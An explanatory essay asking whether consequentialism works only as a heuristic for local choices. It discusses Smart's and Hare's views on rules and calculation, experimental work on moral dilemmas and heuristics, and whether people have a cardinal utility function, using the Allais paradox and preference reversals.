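# Consequentialism as a decision heuristic: does it fail as a moral theory for institutions and the long run?

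## What does it mean to call consequentialism a heuristic rather than a theory?

Consequentialism, one of the main families of theory in moral philosophy, is the view that what we ought to do depends only on how good the outcomes are. A consequentialist who thinks it wrong to break a promise will point to the effects of breaking it, such as the harm to someone who was relying on it, and will give no weight to the promise itself. Deontologists, the traditional opponents of consequentialists, think that promises, rights and duties matter in themselves. Virtue ethicists look first to the character of the person who acts.

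Some people who weigh consequences every day, and think everyone should, deny that consequentialism is a complete moral theory. They regard it as a rule of thumb that works well for ordinary choices but fails for designing institutions or shaping the far future. Many of them also say that the quantities it tells us to add up do not exist in a form that can be added.

The definition above leaves open which outcomes are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but it is consequentialist because it judges acts only by their consequences. A consequentialist therefore also needs an account of good outcomes. The most influential one is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in England from the late eighteenth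 century. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, counting everyone's equally.

Utilitarians add three commitments to consequentialism. Welfarism is the claim that nothing except well-being makes an outcome better or worse. Impartiality is the claim that a given amount of well-being counts the same whoever has it. Aggregation is the claim that the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, describes how the pieces work together. Take a person who can do any of seven acts, and imagine the whole world that would result from each. For each world, add up the lifetime well-being of every creature in it:

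V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Consequentialism then ranks the worlds by V. An act is right if it leads to the top-ranked world, or to one of them if several tie.

Eggleston mentions a dispute over widening a road, and invented numbers can show how the formula applies to it. If 1,000 commuters would each gain 2 units of well-being and 50 residents would each lose 30, the total gain of 2,000 outweighs the loss of 1,500, and the road should be widened. If each resident would lose 50 units, the loss of 2,500 outweighs the gain, and the road should stay as it is, even though twenty times as many people would gain as lose. "The greatest happiness of the greatest number" is a misleading slogan for utilitarianism because the number of winners matters only through its effect on the sum. When outcomes are uncertain, many utilitarians multiply the value of each possible result by its probability. A one-in-four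 chance of saving 200 lives then beats a certainty of saving 40, because it saves 50 on average.

Eggleston notes that the sum covers any being, in any place, at any time, so students who enjoy Plato's dialogues today are still adding to the moral value of things people did more than two thousand years ago. Each u in the sum has to come from a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent a person's preferences or well-being, and everyone's numbers have to be in the same unit.

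### A standard and a method

Nobody could work out such a sum before acting, and critics have often treated this as a refutation. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they were confusing an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can apply it, while a decision procedure is the method a person or body actually uses to choose. The two can differ without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares them to an investor's standard and method. An investment is good because of its total return, yet the best way to get a good return may be to buy an index fund and stop trying to pick winners.

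Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculation before every moral judgement, and Sidgwick wrote that the end which supplies the criterion need not be "the end at which we consciously aim". For their successors, as Eggleston puts it, the ideal decision procedure for a given person is the one that would lead to the most well-being if that person used it. For most people that is probably some version of common-sense morality, with its regard for honesty, promises and friendship. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, likewise argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

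Some philosophers object that a criterion nobody consults serves no purpose. The usual answer is that people can consult it occasionally, when they choose between decision methods or revise one that has stopped working.

### What a heuristic is

A heuristic is a simple decision procedure that ignores some information and gives good results in certain conditions. A shopper who wants the tastiest tomato cannot taste them all, so he goes by colour and firmness. The rule works as long as colour and firmness indicate taste, and it stops working if growers start breeding tomatoes for looks.

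Doctors use heuristics too. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, describe a way to sort incoming heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the patient is over 62.5 years old, and how far over makes no difference. The doctor does not weigh the answers or add them up, and sometimes the first answer is enough to classify the patient.

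Psychologists used to assume that heuristics save effort by sacrificing accuracy. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) reject this assumption in *Heuristic decision making*. They argue that many real decisions do not meet the conditions that "rational" statistical models require, so how well a heuristic performs must be tested. Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan conclude in *Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations* that researchers should specify the conditions under which a given heuristic performs well.

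Utilitarians who accept Bales's distinction usually treat "keep your promises" as the heuristic and total well-being as the standard. Calling consequentialism a heuristic reverses this, making the weighing of consequences the shortcut. A person who weighs consequences in daily life considers a few foreseeable effects on people nearby and leaves out remote effects, precedent and often any promise involved.

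A heuristic also has to be good at something, as the shopper's rule is good at finding tasty tomatoes. If the only merit of weighing consequences is that it is good at bringing about good outcomes, then a critic who calls it a heuristic still seems to be judging methods by their outcomes, as Bales's utilitarian does. To avoid this, the critic has to name some other standard, such as respect for rights or terms that everyone could accept, and explain why weighing consequences tends to meet that standard in small matters.

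### The thesis in conversation

The thesis often comes up in informal discussion, before anyone has drawn these distinctions. In one online exchange, a writer recalled telling people that anyone who cares what happens should think about what each possible action will lead to. The writer thought this was plainly true as everyday advice, but when the writer called it "consequentialism", the conversation would turn to organ harvesting, terrorists and consent. One reader replied that the listeners had understood the word correctly, because in philosophy it names a moral theory, and those are the standard objections to it.

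Another reader thought the everyday habit worked particularly well for public policy. A sceptic replied that this would require predicting the results of policies with reasonable accuracy. Someone answered that a rational consequentialist would surely allow for the odds of unforeseen harm, but the sceptic said the heuristic was for actual people, not perfectly rational agents. Someone else suggested that officials get by because they aim only at stand-ins for the ultimate good, such as the number of lives a road-safety budget will save. Another participant was baffled by the premise, because nearly every consequentialist they knew held the reverse view, accepting the moral theory but doubting that it made the best everyday guide.

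The online essay *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete* makes a related complaint. It accepts consequentialist thinking for goals that are easy to describe as end states, such as making money or removing a certain amount of disease, but argues that play and respect for other people's wishes fit it badly, because their point lies in what one does. A reader of the essay commented that consequentialism fails when pushed too far into extreme cases, but that everything does. If every moral theory breaks down at the extremes, a breakdown there does not count against consequentialism in particular.

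### Four claims

The case for "only a heuristic" combines four claims that need separate evidence:

1. Weighing consequences works for local choices, meaning choices that affect few people, soon, and leave the surrounding rules and other people's behaviour unchanged.
2. It fails for institutions: laws, markets, courts and other lasting systems of rules.
3. It fails for the long run.
4. There is no utility function of the kind that utilitarians need.

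Critics who press the claim about institutions tend to stress ignorance. An Econlib post (2013) argues that many consequentialists are suspiciously certain of their policy views, since a strict consequentialist must drop a favourite policy as soon as a rival's expected net benefit is one cent higher, and nobody has time to study more than a small fraction of the relevant evidence. *Consequentialism, compassion and confidence* (Crooked Timber, 2009) attributes Communist leaders' sacrifice of millions of lives for a future utopia to gross overconfidence about predicting long-term consequences. Both arguments concern what happens when fallible people use consequentialism as a decision procedure, not whether it is correct as a criterion of rightness.

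The claim about the long run can be extended into an argument against consequentialism as a theory. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter that examines this argument one premise at a time, presents it roughly as follows. We have no idea what most of the long-term effects of our acts will be, so we cannot tell which act has the higher expected value. But an adequate ethical theory must be able to guide action and cannot rest on reasons beyond our grasp, so consequentialism is not an adequate theory. The last premise is especially important because it rules out the defence that a criterion can be true but unusable.

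Utility functions become difficult when they must compare two people's preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jones wants something done and Smith wants it left undone. An observer can learn what each prefers by asking what they would choose, but this doesn't show whose preference is stronger, since Jones and Smith may simply choose differently when their preferences conflict. Consequentialists have proposed many solutions, but none has won general agreement.

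This last claim is hard to reconcile with the first. If Jones's gain and Smith's loss have no common unit, they lack one even when only Jones and Smith are involved, so the problem affects local choices too. A defender of the heuristic view has to explain how people manage without the sum in small cases, or why a rough sum is good enough there but not elsewhere. The claims about institutions and the long run avoid this problem, because both could be true even if everyone's well-being could be measured and compared perfectly.

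### What "large scale" and "fail" can mean

A choice can be "large scale" because it affects very many people, changes the rules people live by, or has effects far into the future. These often go together, but not always. A health ministry that gives ten million children a single dose of a vitamin quickly affects a great many people without changing the rules. Twelve households that adopt a new way to settle disputes change the rules for only a few dozen people. Eggleston repeats an example in which an ordinary couple has a child whose descendants, generations later, include Hitler. The couple changed no rules and dealt with nobody outside the family, yet their act was among the causes of the Holocaust.

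When many people are affected, the gains and losses are hard to compare, and distant effects are hard to know. New rules add the problem of predicting how others will respond. Lyons, in *The Moral Opacity of Utilitarianism*, shows with just two people how that can upset the calculation. Alice and Barbara sing together. The result is best when Alice takes the high part and Barbara the low, and merely good when they swap. If Barbara is singing high, the best thing Alice can do is sing low, and Barbara's best response is then to stay high. Each has acted perfectly by the utilitarian standard, but together they have missed the better performance. They could reach it only by both switching parts at once, and rules exist in large part to bring about such joint changes.

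A critic who says that consequentialism fails may mean that the sum of good and bad effects exists but cannot be calculated, or that there is no such sum, just as no total results from adding a temperature to a weight. These objections call for different replies. Lyons draws a similar distinction. He calls utilitarianism *opaque* if it is practically impossible to work out what it requires, and *ambiguous* if it has no determinate requirements. His own argument for ambiguity is about principles rather than sums. Utilitarians may judge acts, rules or motives by their effects on well-being, these judgements can conflict, and he suspects that no single principle has the best claim to represent the view.

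The distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure helps only against the objection that nobody can calculate the sum. A consequentialist can accept that objection and keep the criterion, unless the cluelessness argument's premise about guiding action is correct. But if there is no sum, the criterion has nothing to refer to, and the distinction doesn't help.

Two rival views reverse parts of this picture. The first is that utilitarianism suits governments better than individuals. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, for example, treats it as a guide to public policy and not to personal morality. The second, shared by R. M. Hare and many other utilitarians, is that consequentialism is the true standard but a poor method for quick choices. The online essay *Commonsense good, creative good* illustrates the second view with vegans who give every vegan restaurant five stars to help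 the cause. Good restaurants then struggle to stand out, the food gets worse, and other people begin to wonder what else vegans are exaggerating. The essayist believes that outcomes decide whether an action is a good idea, but distrusts this sort of reasoning about everyday matters.

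## Does weighing consequences work well for quick, local choices?

Many utilitarians share the essayist's distrust of clever reasoning about restaurant reviews. This is awkward for the view that consequentialism is a heuristic, because the heuristic is supposed to work for small everyday choices.

### When a rough sum is good enough

A rough weighing of consequences should work well when a choice affects few people, its effects come early, other people go on behaving as before, and one measure, such as lives saved, covers everything important at stake. Local choices meet the first three conditions by definition. The chooser can consider everyone affected, early effects are easier to predict and to learn from, and changes in other people's behavior will not make the chooser's predictions wrong.

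Suppose a medic reaches four people after a rockfall, one hour before a helicopter can take them to hospital. Ana needs the full hour, which would raise her chance of survival from 10% to 70%. Ben, Carla and Dev need twenty minutes each. Treatment would raise Ben's chance from 40% to 80%, Carla's from 30% to 80% and Dev's from 50% to 80%. Treating Ana would save 0.6 lives on average, while treating the other three would save 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2.

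The medic has to guess these percentages, but the guesses can be poor without changing the answer. Even if Ana were certain to die untreated and certain to live if treated, spending the hour on her would save only one life. If the medic is right about Ana, the other three gains would have to be half the medic's estimates for the two options to be equally good.

The medic also doesn't need a utility function, because lives can be counted without asking how much well-being each one contains. This helps explain how people could weigh consequences in small cases even if well-being has no common unit. Counting every life equally is a moral assumption, though, and many people who reject consequentialism share it.

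The method runs into problems when one of its conditions no longer holds. If Ben, Carla and Dev risked losing a hand rather than their lives, the medic would have to compare an expected 0.6 lives with an expected 1.2 hands, and arithmetic can't determine how many hands are equivalent to a life. If the medic ran a town clinic the same way for years, patients would learn which symptoms get attention and start reporting them.

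### Rules of thumb and trained intuitions

J. J. C. Smart defends the opposing view in *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), which pairs his case for the theory with Bernard Williams's case against it. Smart is an act-utilitarian, so he judges each act by its own consequences, but he expects a sensible act-utilitarian to follow rules of thumb much of the time. Someone who sees a stranger drowning has no time to consider whether the stranger is a dangerous criminal, or whether the sight of a rescue will give a timid onlooker a heart attack. He knows that saving a drowning person is almost always right, "and in he goes". Smart adds that a person who worked out the effects of keeping every trivial promise would go mad, and that a man who sees that his wife is tired should simply offer to wash the dishes.

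Smart thinks bias, as well as haste, can be a reason to rely on ordinary rules. He imagines someone choosing between two jobs who has informally promised to take the one with lower pay. That person may underestimate the loss of trust that breaking the promise would cause, and overestimate the good he could do with the higher salary. If he suspects himself of this, he may come closer to what an unbiased utilitarian would advise by following the ordinary rule of keeping promises. The philosopher G. E. Moore went further and argued that nobody should ever think as an act-utilitarian in a concrete case. Smart finds this exaggerated. He treats the rules as rough guides and thinks people should weigh the consequences when they have time to deliberate.

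Smart also separates the *right* act, which in fact has the best results, from the *rational* act, which is likely to have them on the available evidence. A man who rescued a drowning stranger from a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, and then learned the stranger was Hitler, would have acted rationally but wrongly. Smart would still praise him, and perhaps give him a medal, to encourage other rescuers. The example also raises a problem for the thesis, because the rescue looked like a local choice and nobody on the riverbank could have known that it was not. When Smart discusses ordinary decisions, he assumes that remote effects are negligible or cancel out, and anyone who calls a choice "local" makes much the same assumption.

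R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, developed the division between rules and reflection into a theory of two levels of moral thinking, most fully in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as "keep promises" and "do not lie", which they learned early and feel guilty about breaking. At the critical level, they think more slowly and consider the preferences of everyone affected, in order to choose which principles to teach and to settle conflicts between them. Hare imagines an "archangel", who needs no intuitions because he knows everything, thinks instantly and has no bias, and a "prole", who cannot think critically and depends entirely on intuitions. Real people fall between these extremes and use both levels, so the theory does not require an elite to keep the utilitarian standard secret from everyone else.

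Hare thinks we should rely on intuitions because we lack time and information and are prone to special pleading, the habit of concluding that the best outcome is the one that suits us. He wants these intuitions to be firm, and a hypothetical example illustrates why. Suppose that on 100 occasions a person judges that breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it, and is right on ten of them. Each correct breach gains 5 units of well-being, and each mistaken one loses 2. Acting on the judgement every time gains 50 units and loses 180, so the person would do better to keep every promise. Acting on the judgement would do more good than harm only if it were correct more than two times in seven, or about 29% of the time. A utilitarian can therefore recommend a rule while knowing that it will sometimes give the wrong answer, provided that nobody can reliably identify the exceptions.

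### What the thesis can reply

Local choices are not always quick. A family may spend months deciding whether to take a job in another town, though the decision affects few people outside the household. Smart describes a man who considers emigrating to a tropical country, weighs the pleasanter life against the chance of epidemic disease or a change of government, and reaches a sensible view without numbers. The objection that people lack time to weigh consequences does not apply to choices like these, and Smart wants people to weigh consequences when making them.

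Rules also leave some choices open. "Help the injured" does not settle whether the medic should begin with Ana or Carla, and a rule that did, such as "save the most lives per minute", would just be a shorter statement of the calculation. On Hare's theory, the medic moves up to the critical level when principles conflict. But if this happens often in small matters and takes only a few seconds, the two levels are less separate than Hare suggests.

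A more serious reply is that Hare's critical thinker selects principles by asking what would follow if people in general accepted them. This requires predicting the behaviour of very many people over a long time, which critics of large-scale consequentialism think nobody can do. If they are right, Hare weighs consequences where doing so is least reliable. He can answer that critical thinkers start with common rules that have survived long use and whose results are visible. A commenter on the online essay *Consequentialism is for making decisions* similarly suggests that the rules of traditional societies look, in retrospect, like gradual adaptations that bring about desirable results. This answer is plausible for promises and honesty, but it implies that those rules owe much more to accumulated experience than to calculation.

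Smart's example of the two jobs meets all or nearly all of the four conditions for a good rough estimate of consequences, but he still expects the estimate to go wrong because the person making it wants a particular answer. The thesis therefore needs a fifth condition, that the chooser should have no strong stake in the result. A medic choosing between strangers meets this condition, while people deciding whether to keep their own inconvenient promises usually do not.

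The same commenter points out that people who each weigh consequences for themselves, and make different approximations, will fail to coordinate. They can also fail to coordinate when their calculations agree. Two medics at the rockfall might both rank Carla first and run to her, whereas a rule that each starts from a different end of the line would prevent this. So rules can work better than case-by-case weighing even in a choice that involves six people and one hour.

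### Are consequentialist answers the quick ones?

Smart and Hare assume that people apply rules quickly and weigh consequences slowly. The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory seems to support this assumption. According to the theory, fast emotional responses typically produce deontological judgements, while slower, effortful reasoning typically produces consequentialist ones.

Most of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which the only way to save several people is to harm one. In the *switch* dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Researchers call the choice that saves more lives "utilitarian". Most people accept diverting the trolley, but most reject pushing the stranger.

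Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains in 2001 while they considered such stories. Stories like the footbridge case, in which the harm is direct and physical, produced more activity in areas the researchers linked to emotion. Stories like the switch case produced more in areas linked to working memory. People who approved of direct harm also took much longer to answer. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), Quinlan and Cohen object that the scans showed a difference between types of story, but not between people who approved of pushing and people who refused.

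Experiments that interfere with slow thinking test the theory more directly. If consequentialist answers depend on deliberation, people who have to hurry or do a second mental task at the same time should give fewer of them. Greene's experiment, published in 2008, had 82 participants. A digit-search task did not change how many utilitarian answers they gave, but it delayed those answers by about three-quarters of a second and did not slow deontological answers. Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig then ran two small experiments, with 67 and 80 people. Those who had to answer fast gave more deontological answers, but only in dilemmas about direct physical harm in which strong considerations conflicted.

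Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, putting the same four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The *fumes* dilemma is about redirecting poisonous gas from three hospital patients to one, and the *lifeboat* dilemma is about throwing an injured person overboard to keep a boat afloat.

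| Dilemma | Utilitarian answers under time pressure | Utilitarian answers after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference was within the range of chance. In the footbridge dilemma, which should suit Greene's theory best, hurried people were *more* willing to push. In a separate experiment with 311 Swedish students, a tiring or distracting task moved the overall figure slightly the other way, from 50.7% to 46.0%, again within the range of chance. The time limit may have been too generous to prevent reflection, but there was some evidence against this. Under a shorter limit of seven seconds, 34% of people fell for a simple trick question about probability, compared with 18% of those who had to wait.

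Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies, with 14,003 participants, that put people under time pressure, occupied or tired their minds, or encouraged them to reflect. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but it was only 0.06 standard deviations (psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small) and narrowly missed statistical significance. Small studies with contrary results seemed to be missing from the published record, and when Rehren corrected for this by one standard method, the effect fell to −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely, though, and the studies that had checked that their manipulation worked showed a small but statistically significant effect of 0.11.

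Results vary between individual studies. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) asked 119 Japanese women undergraduates about the trolley problem. Utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% when the students answered intuitively to 43.7% when they deliberated, and to 37.0% after a group discussion. In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) found that better reasoners are more inclined to accept sacrificing one person to save several. These findings are compatible, because people who reason well may favour utilitarian answers without deliberating each time.

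Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this by having each person answer a dilemma twice. People give their first answer under a tight deadline while memorising a complicated visual pattern, which leaves little room for deliberation. They then see the dilemma again and can take as long as they like. If Greene's theory were correct, many people would begin with the deontological answer and switch to the utilitarian one. De Neys (2020) reports in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* that this seldom happens. The great majority of people whose final answer is utilitarian gave the same answer the first time.

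Greene has since accepted that neither utilitarian nor deontological answers are reliably faster. He still believes that different mental processes produce them, based mainly on evidence from patients with brain damage. Patients with injuries to one region behind the forehead, who have weaker emotional reactions, give far more utilitarian answers than healthy people do. Patients with damage to the hippocampus give far more deontological ones. In the version of the theory he now favours, people use one process to picture what each action would cause and value the results, and another to value the action itself from past experience. The second process is close to what Hare meant by a trained intuition.

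### What sacrificial dilemmas leave out

These experiments remove one objection to the thesis, that weighing consequences takes too long for a quick choice. Many people seem to compare five deaths with one immediately. But the experiments are poor evidence that weighing consequences works well in ordinary life, because participants are told the outcomes and never have to predict them, and prediction is where the medic or the job-seeker is likely to go wrong.

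A "utilitarian" answer may also have little to do with utilitarianism. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire built by Kahane, Everett and colleagues, measures two attitudes separately. One is willingness to harm a person to save more people. The other is impartial concern for the well-being of everyone, near or far, which they regard as the positive core of the theory. Someone who would push the stranger off the bridge may simply be less reluctant to harm people. Quinlan and Cohen add that researchers can infer a person's reasoning from the answer only if nobody answers at random, makes mistakes or reasons in some third way. An even split between answers might come from two moral outlooks or from guessing.

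*Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys, 2021) used the two-answer design in seven studies of choices about money, which are closer to everyday life. In the first study, 112 Hungarian students divided small sums between themselves and a stranger. In more than four-fifths of the trials, they made the same choice before and after reflection, whether it was selfish or fair. Tinghög and colleagues likewise found that time pressure did not significantly change how often people gave a few dollars to charity instead of keeping the money. These results suggest that extra thinking time does little to correct selfishness in small choices, and that the bias Smart worried about does not come only from haste.

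In any case, the speed of a judgement is no guide to its quality. De Neys rejects the argument that utilitarian judgements are correct because they come from slow thinking. He disputes both that they come from slow thinking and that slow thinking is correct, and he illustrates the second point with arithmetic. Asked whether (32 − 8) ÷ 4 leaves a remainder, a person can do the calculation or guess from the fact that all the numbers are even. On tests where the shortcut gave the right answer, people with lower scores for cognitive capacity did better than people with higher scores, who tended to do the calculation and sometimes made mistakes.

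### When simple rules beat calculation

Gerd Gigerenzer's account of heuristics explains why a shortcut can be more accurate as well as quicker. He distinguishes situations of *risk*, in which people know all the options, outcomes and probabilities, from situations of *uncertainty*, in which they don't. Under risk, calculation gives the best answer. Under uncertainty, people have to estimate the probabilities from limited experience, and the error in their predictions has three parts:

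total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that comes from using too simple a picture of the world. Variance is the error that comes from reading too much into the particular cases one has seen. Noise is the error nobody could predict. A method that considers many factors has little bias, but it needs a lot of data to keep its variance down. A rule that ignores most of the information has more bias but much less variance, so it tends to predict better when experience is scarce and the future is uncertain.

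The review by Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier gives an example from business. To predict which past customers will buy again, managers can use a statistical model of purchasing, or they can assume that anyone who has bought nothing for nine months will not return. The nine-month rule classified 83% of a clothing retailer's customers correctly, compared with 75% for the model. For an airline, the figures were 77% and 74%.

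The medic's method counts as a simple rule because it ignores the patients' ages, jobs and families, and anything that happens after they reach hospital. So the dispute between Smart's rules of thumb and a rough weighing of consequences is largely about which of two kinds of simple rule works better. On Gigerenzer's approach, we would settle it by testing each in the conditions where people would use it. This is feasible for triage, because a hospital soon learns who survived. Nobody keeps a comparable record of promises kept and broken, so the case for following the ordinary rule about promises rests on general experience and what we know about our own bias.

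## Do people have a well-defined, cardinal utility function?

A hospital can judge a triage rule by counting survivors, because each life counts as one, but counting did not help the medic compare the loss of lives with the loss of hands. A utilitarian would compare them by how much each loss would reduce well-being, which requires a scale of well-being. The most developed proposal bases this scale on a person's own preferences.

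### From a ranking to a scale

Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can represent her ranking by assigning Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff the numbers 1, 2 and 3, or equally well 1, 2 and 1,000, because only the order matters. Such numbers are called ordinal utilities. They do not show whether she finds Bangkok almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

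Utilitarians need more than a ranking of outcomes, because sums and averages depend on the gaps between numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles. One gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and the other gives an even chance of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers represent the preferences just as well, but the second gamble now has an average of 5 and looks better.

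Cardinal utilities have meaningful gaps, as degrees of temperature do. To find the gaps, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed in 1944 that we look at choices between lotteries. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested much the same in 1926. Offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with probability *p* and to Amsterdam otherwise. Raise *p* until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens at three-quarters, and we call Amsterdam 0 and Cardiff 1, then

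u(Bangkok) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75

On this scale, going from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times as big a gain as going from Bangkok to Cardiff. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had called Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have been 4, and the first gain would still be three times the second. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ only in where zero is and how big a degree is. The utility function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, so u and a·u + b represent the same preferences whenever a is greater than zero.

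The scale also predicts choices the traveller has not yet made. A lottery with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam is worth 0.8, so she should prefer it to Bangkok. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam is worth 0.375, so she should find it exactly as good as a 37.5% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. If she doesn't, the number 0.75 records only her answer to one question, not how much she likes Bangkok.

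### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the predictions all hold if the traveller's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A in her eyes, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if she ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
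- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise.

The result also assumes that she cares only about the overall chance of each outcome, not whether one draw or three decide it. A person meets all the axioms if and only if she has a utility function of the kind just described, and she then always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

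The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money indefinitely. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small sum to get A back. She ends up with what she started with, minus the money, and would agree to repeat the trades. Many people also say they would not risk death for £10, however small the probability, which would violate continuity. But Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the same people would cross a road to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

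### Do people meet them?

Independence is the axiom that people most famously break, in a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
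| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could be sure of $2,400. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the bigger prize. When the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put choices with these odds and amounts to 72 people in the 1970s, 82% took L2 in the first choice and 83% took L3 in the second. But the last column is the same within each pair, and without it the two choices are identical. In terms of utility, the preference for L2 means that

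0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0)

and the preference for L3 means that the left-hand side is the smaller. No utility function can satisfy both.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, made Allais's choices, decided that he had made a mistake and changed his mind. Other theorists think the choices are reasonable and the outcomes are badly described. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is also disappointed, and counting that disappointment as part of the outcome removes the conflict with independence. But if we can redescribe outcomes without limit, no choice could ever violate the axioms.

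Preference reversals are harder to explain away. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported them in 1971, using pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. The "P-bet" has a high probability of a modest prize, and the "$-bet" has a low probability of a large one. In one pair, the P-bet offers 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.86. The $-bet offers 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances of losing $1.50, for an average of $3.85. People choose which bet they would rather play, and separately name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. Suppose one of them prices the P-bet at $4 and the $-bet at $6. She prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, regards the $-bet as equal to $6, prefers $6 to $4, and regards $4 as equal to the P-bet, so her preferences form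 a circle.

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected, among other things, that people had been careless because nothing was at stake. They gave six pairs of bets to 44 people who received a flat fee and to 46 others who played for real money. The flat-fee group chose the P-bet 127 times and put a higher price on the $-bet in 71 of those cases, or 56%. The group playing for real money chose the P-bet 99 times and did the same in 69 cases, or 70%. Carelessness should also have produced many reversals in the other direction, but in both groups people who chose the $-bet seldom put a higher price on the P-bet.

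Later work has weakened this result but not overturned it. Researchers usually get selling prices by asking the seller to state a price and then drawing a random offer, which she must accept if it is at least that high. Stating her true price is then best if she satisfies the independence axiom, but people who violate the axiom may have reason to state a different price, so a reversal need not mean that their preferences are circular. However, people still made systematically circular choices in an experiment designed to rule out such explanations. Collins and James (2015) note that Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996, and in some experiments with repetition and feedback the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally, as random mistakes would.

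These results count strongly against the idea that people have a precise utility function that they consult when they choose. They count less strongly against the idea that each person has a function she would follow after enough thought, as Savage did. But someone who takes that view can no longer infer a person's utilities from her actual choices, and needs another reason to believe that the choices she would make after reflection obey the axioms. *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011), an online essay, points out that the theorem doesn't provide that reason, because it shows what follows from the axioms, not that breaking them is irrational.

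### Options that resist ranking

Completeness may fail even for someone who has thought as carefully as anyone could. A woman choosing between a well-paid job in another town and staying near her parents might have all the facts and still be unable to say that either is better. If the two options were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the job better. But when she imagines an extra £200 a year, she still cannot say that the job is better. So the options are not equally good, and neither is better than the other. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument, and Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and several other philosophers used versions of it in the 1970s and 1980s.

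John Broome suggests instead that "better than" may be a vague term, like "bald", and that the job may be a borderline case of being better than staying. In that case it is neither true nor false that the job is better, and we don't need a special relation in which neither option is better and the two are not equal. Broome also argues that this kind of vagueness leaves no room for options that are definitely unrankable. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes this and offers a formal model that allows for both vagueness and definitely unrankable options.

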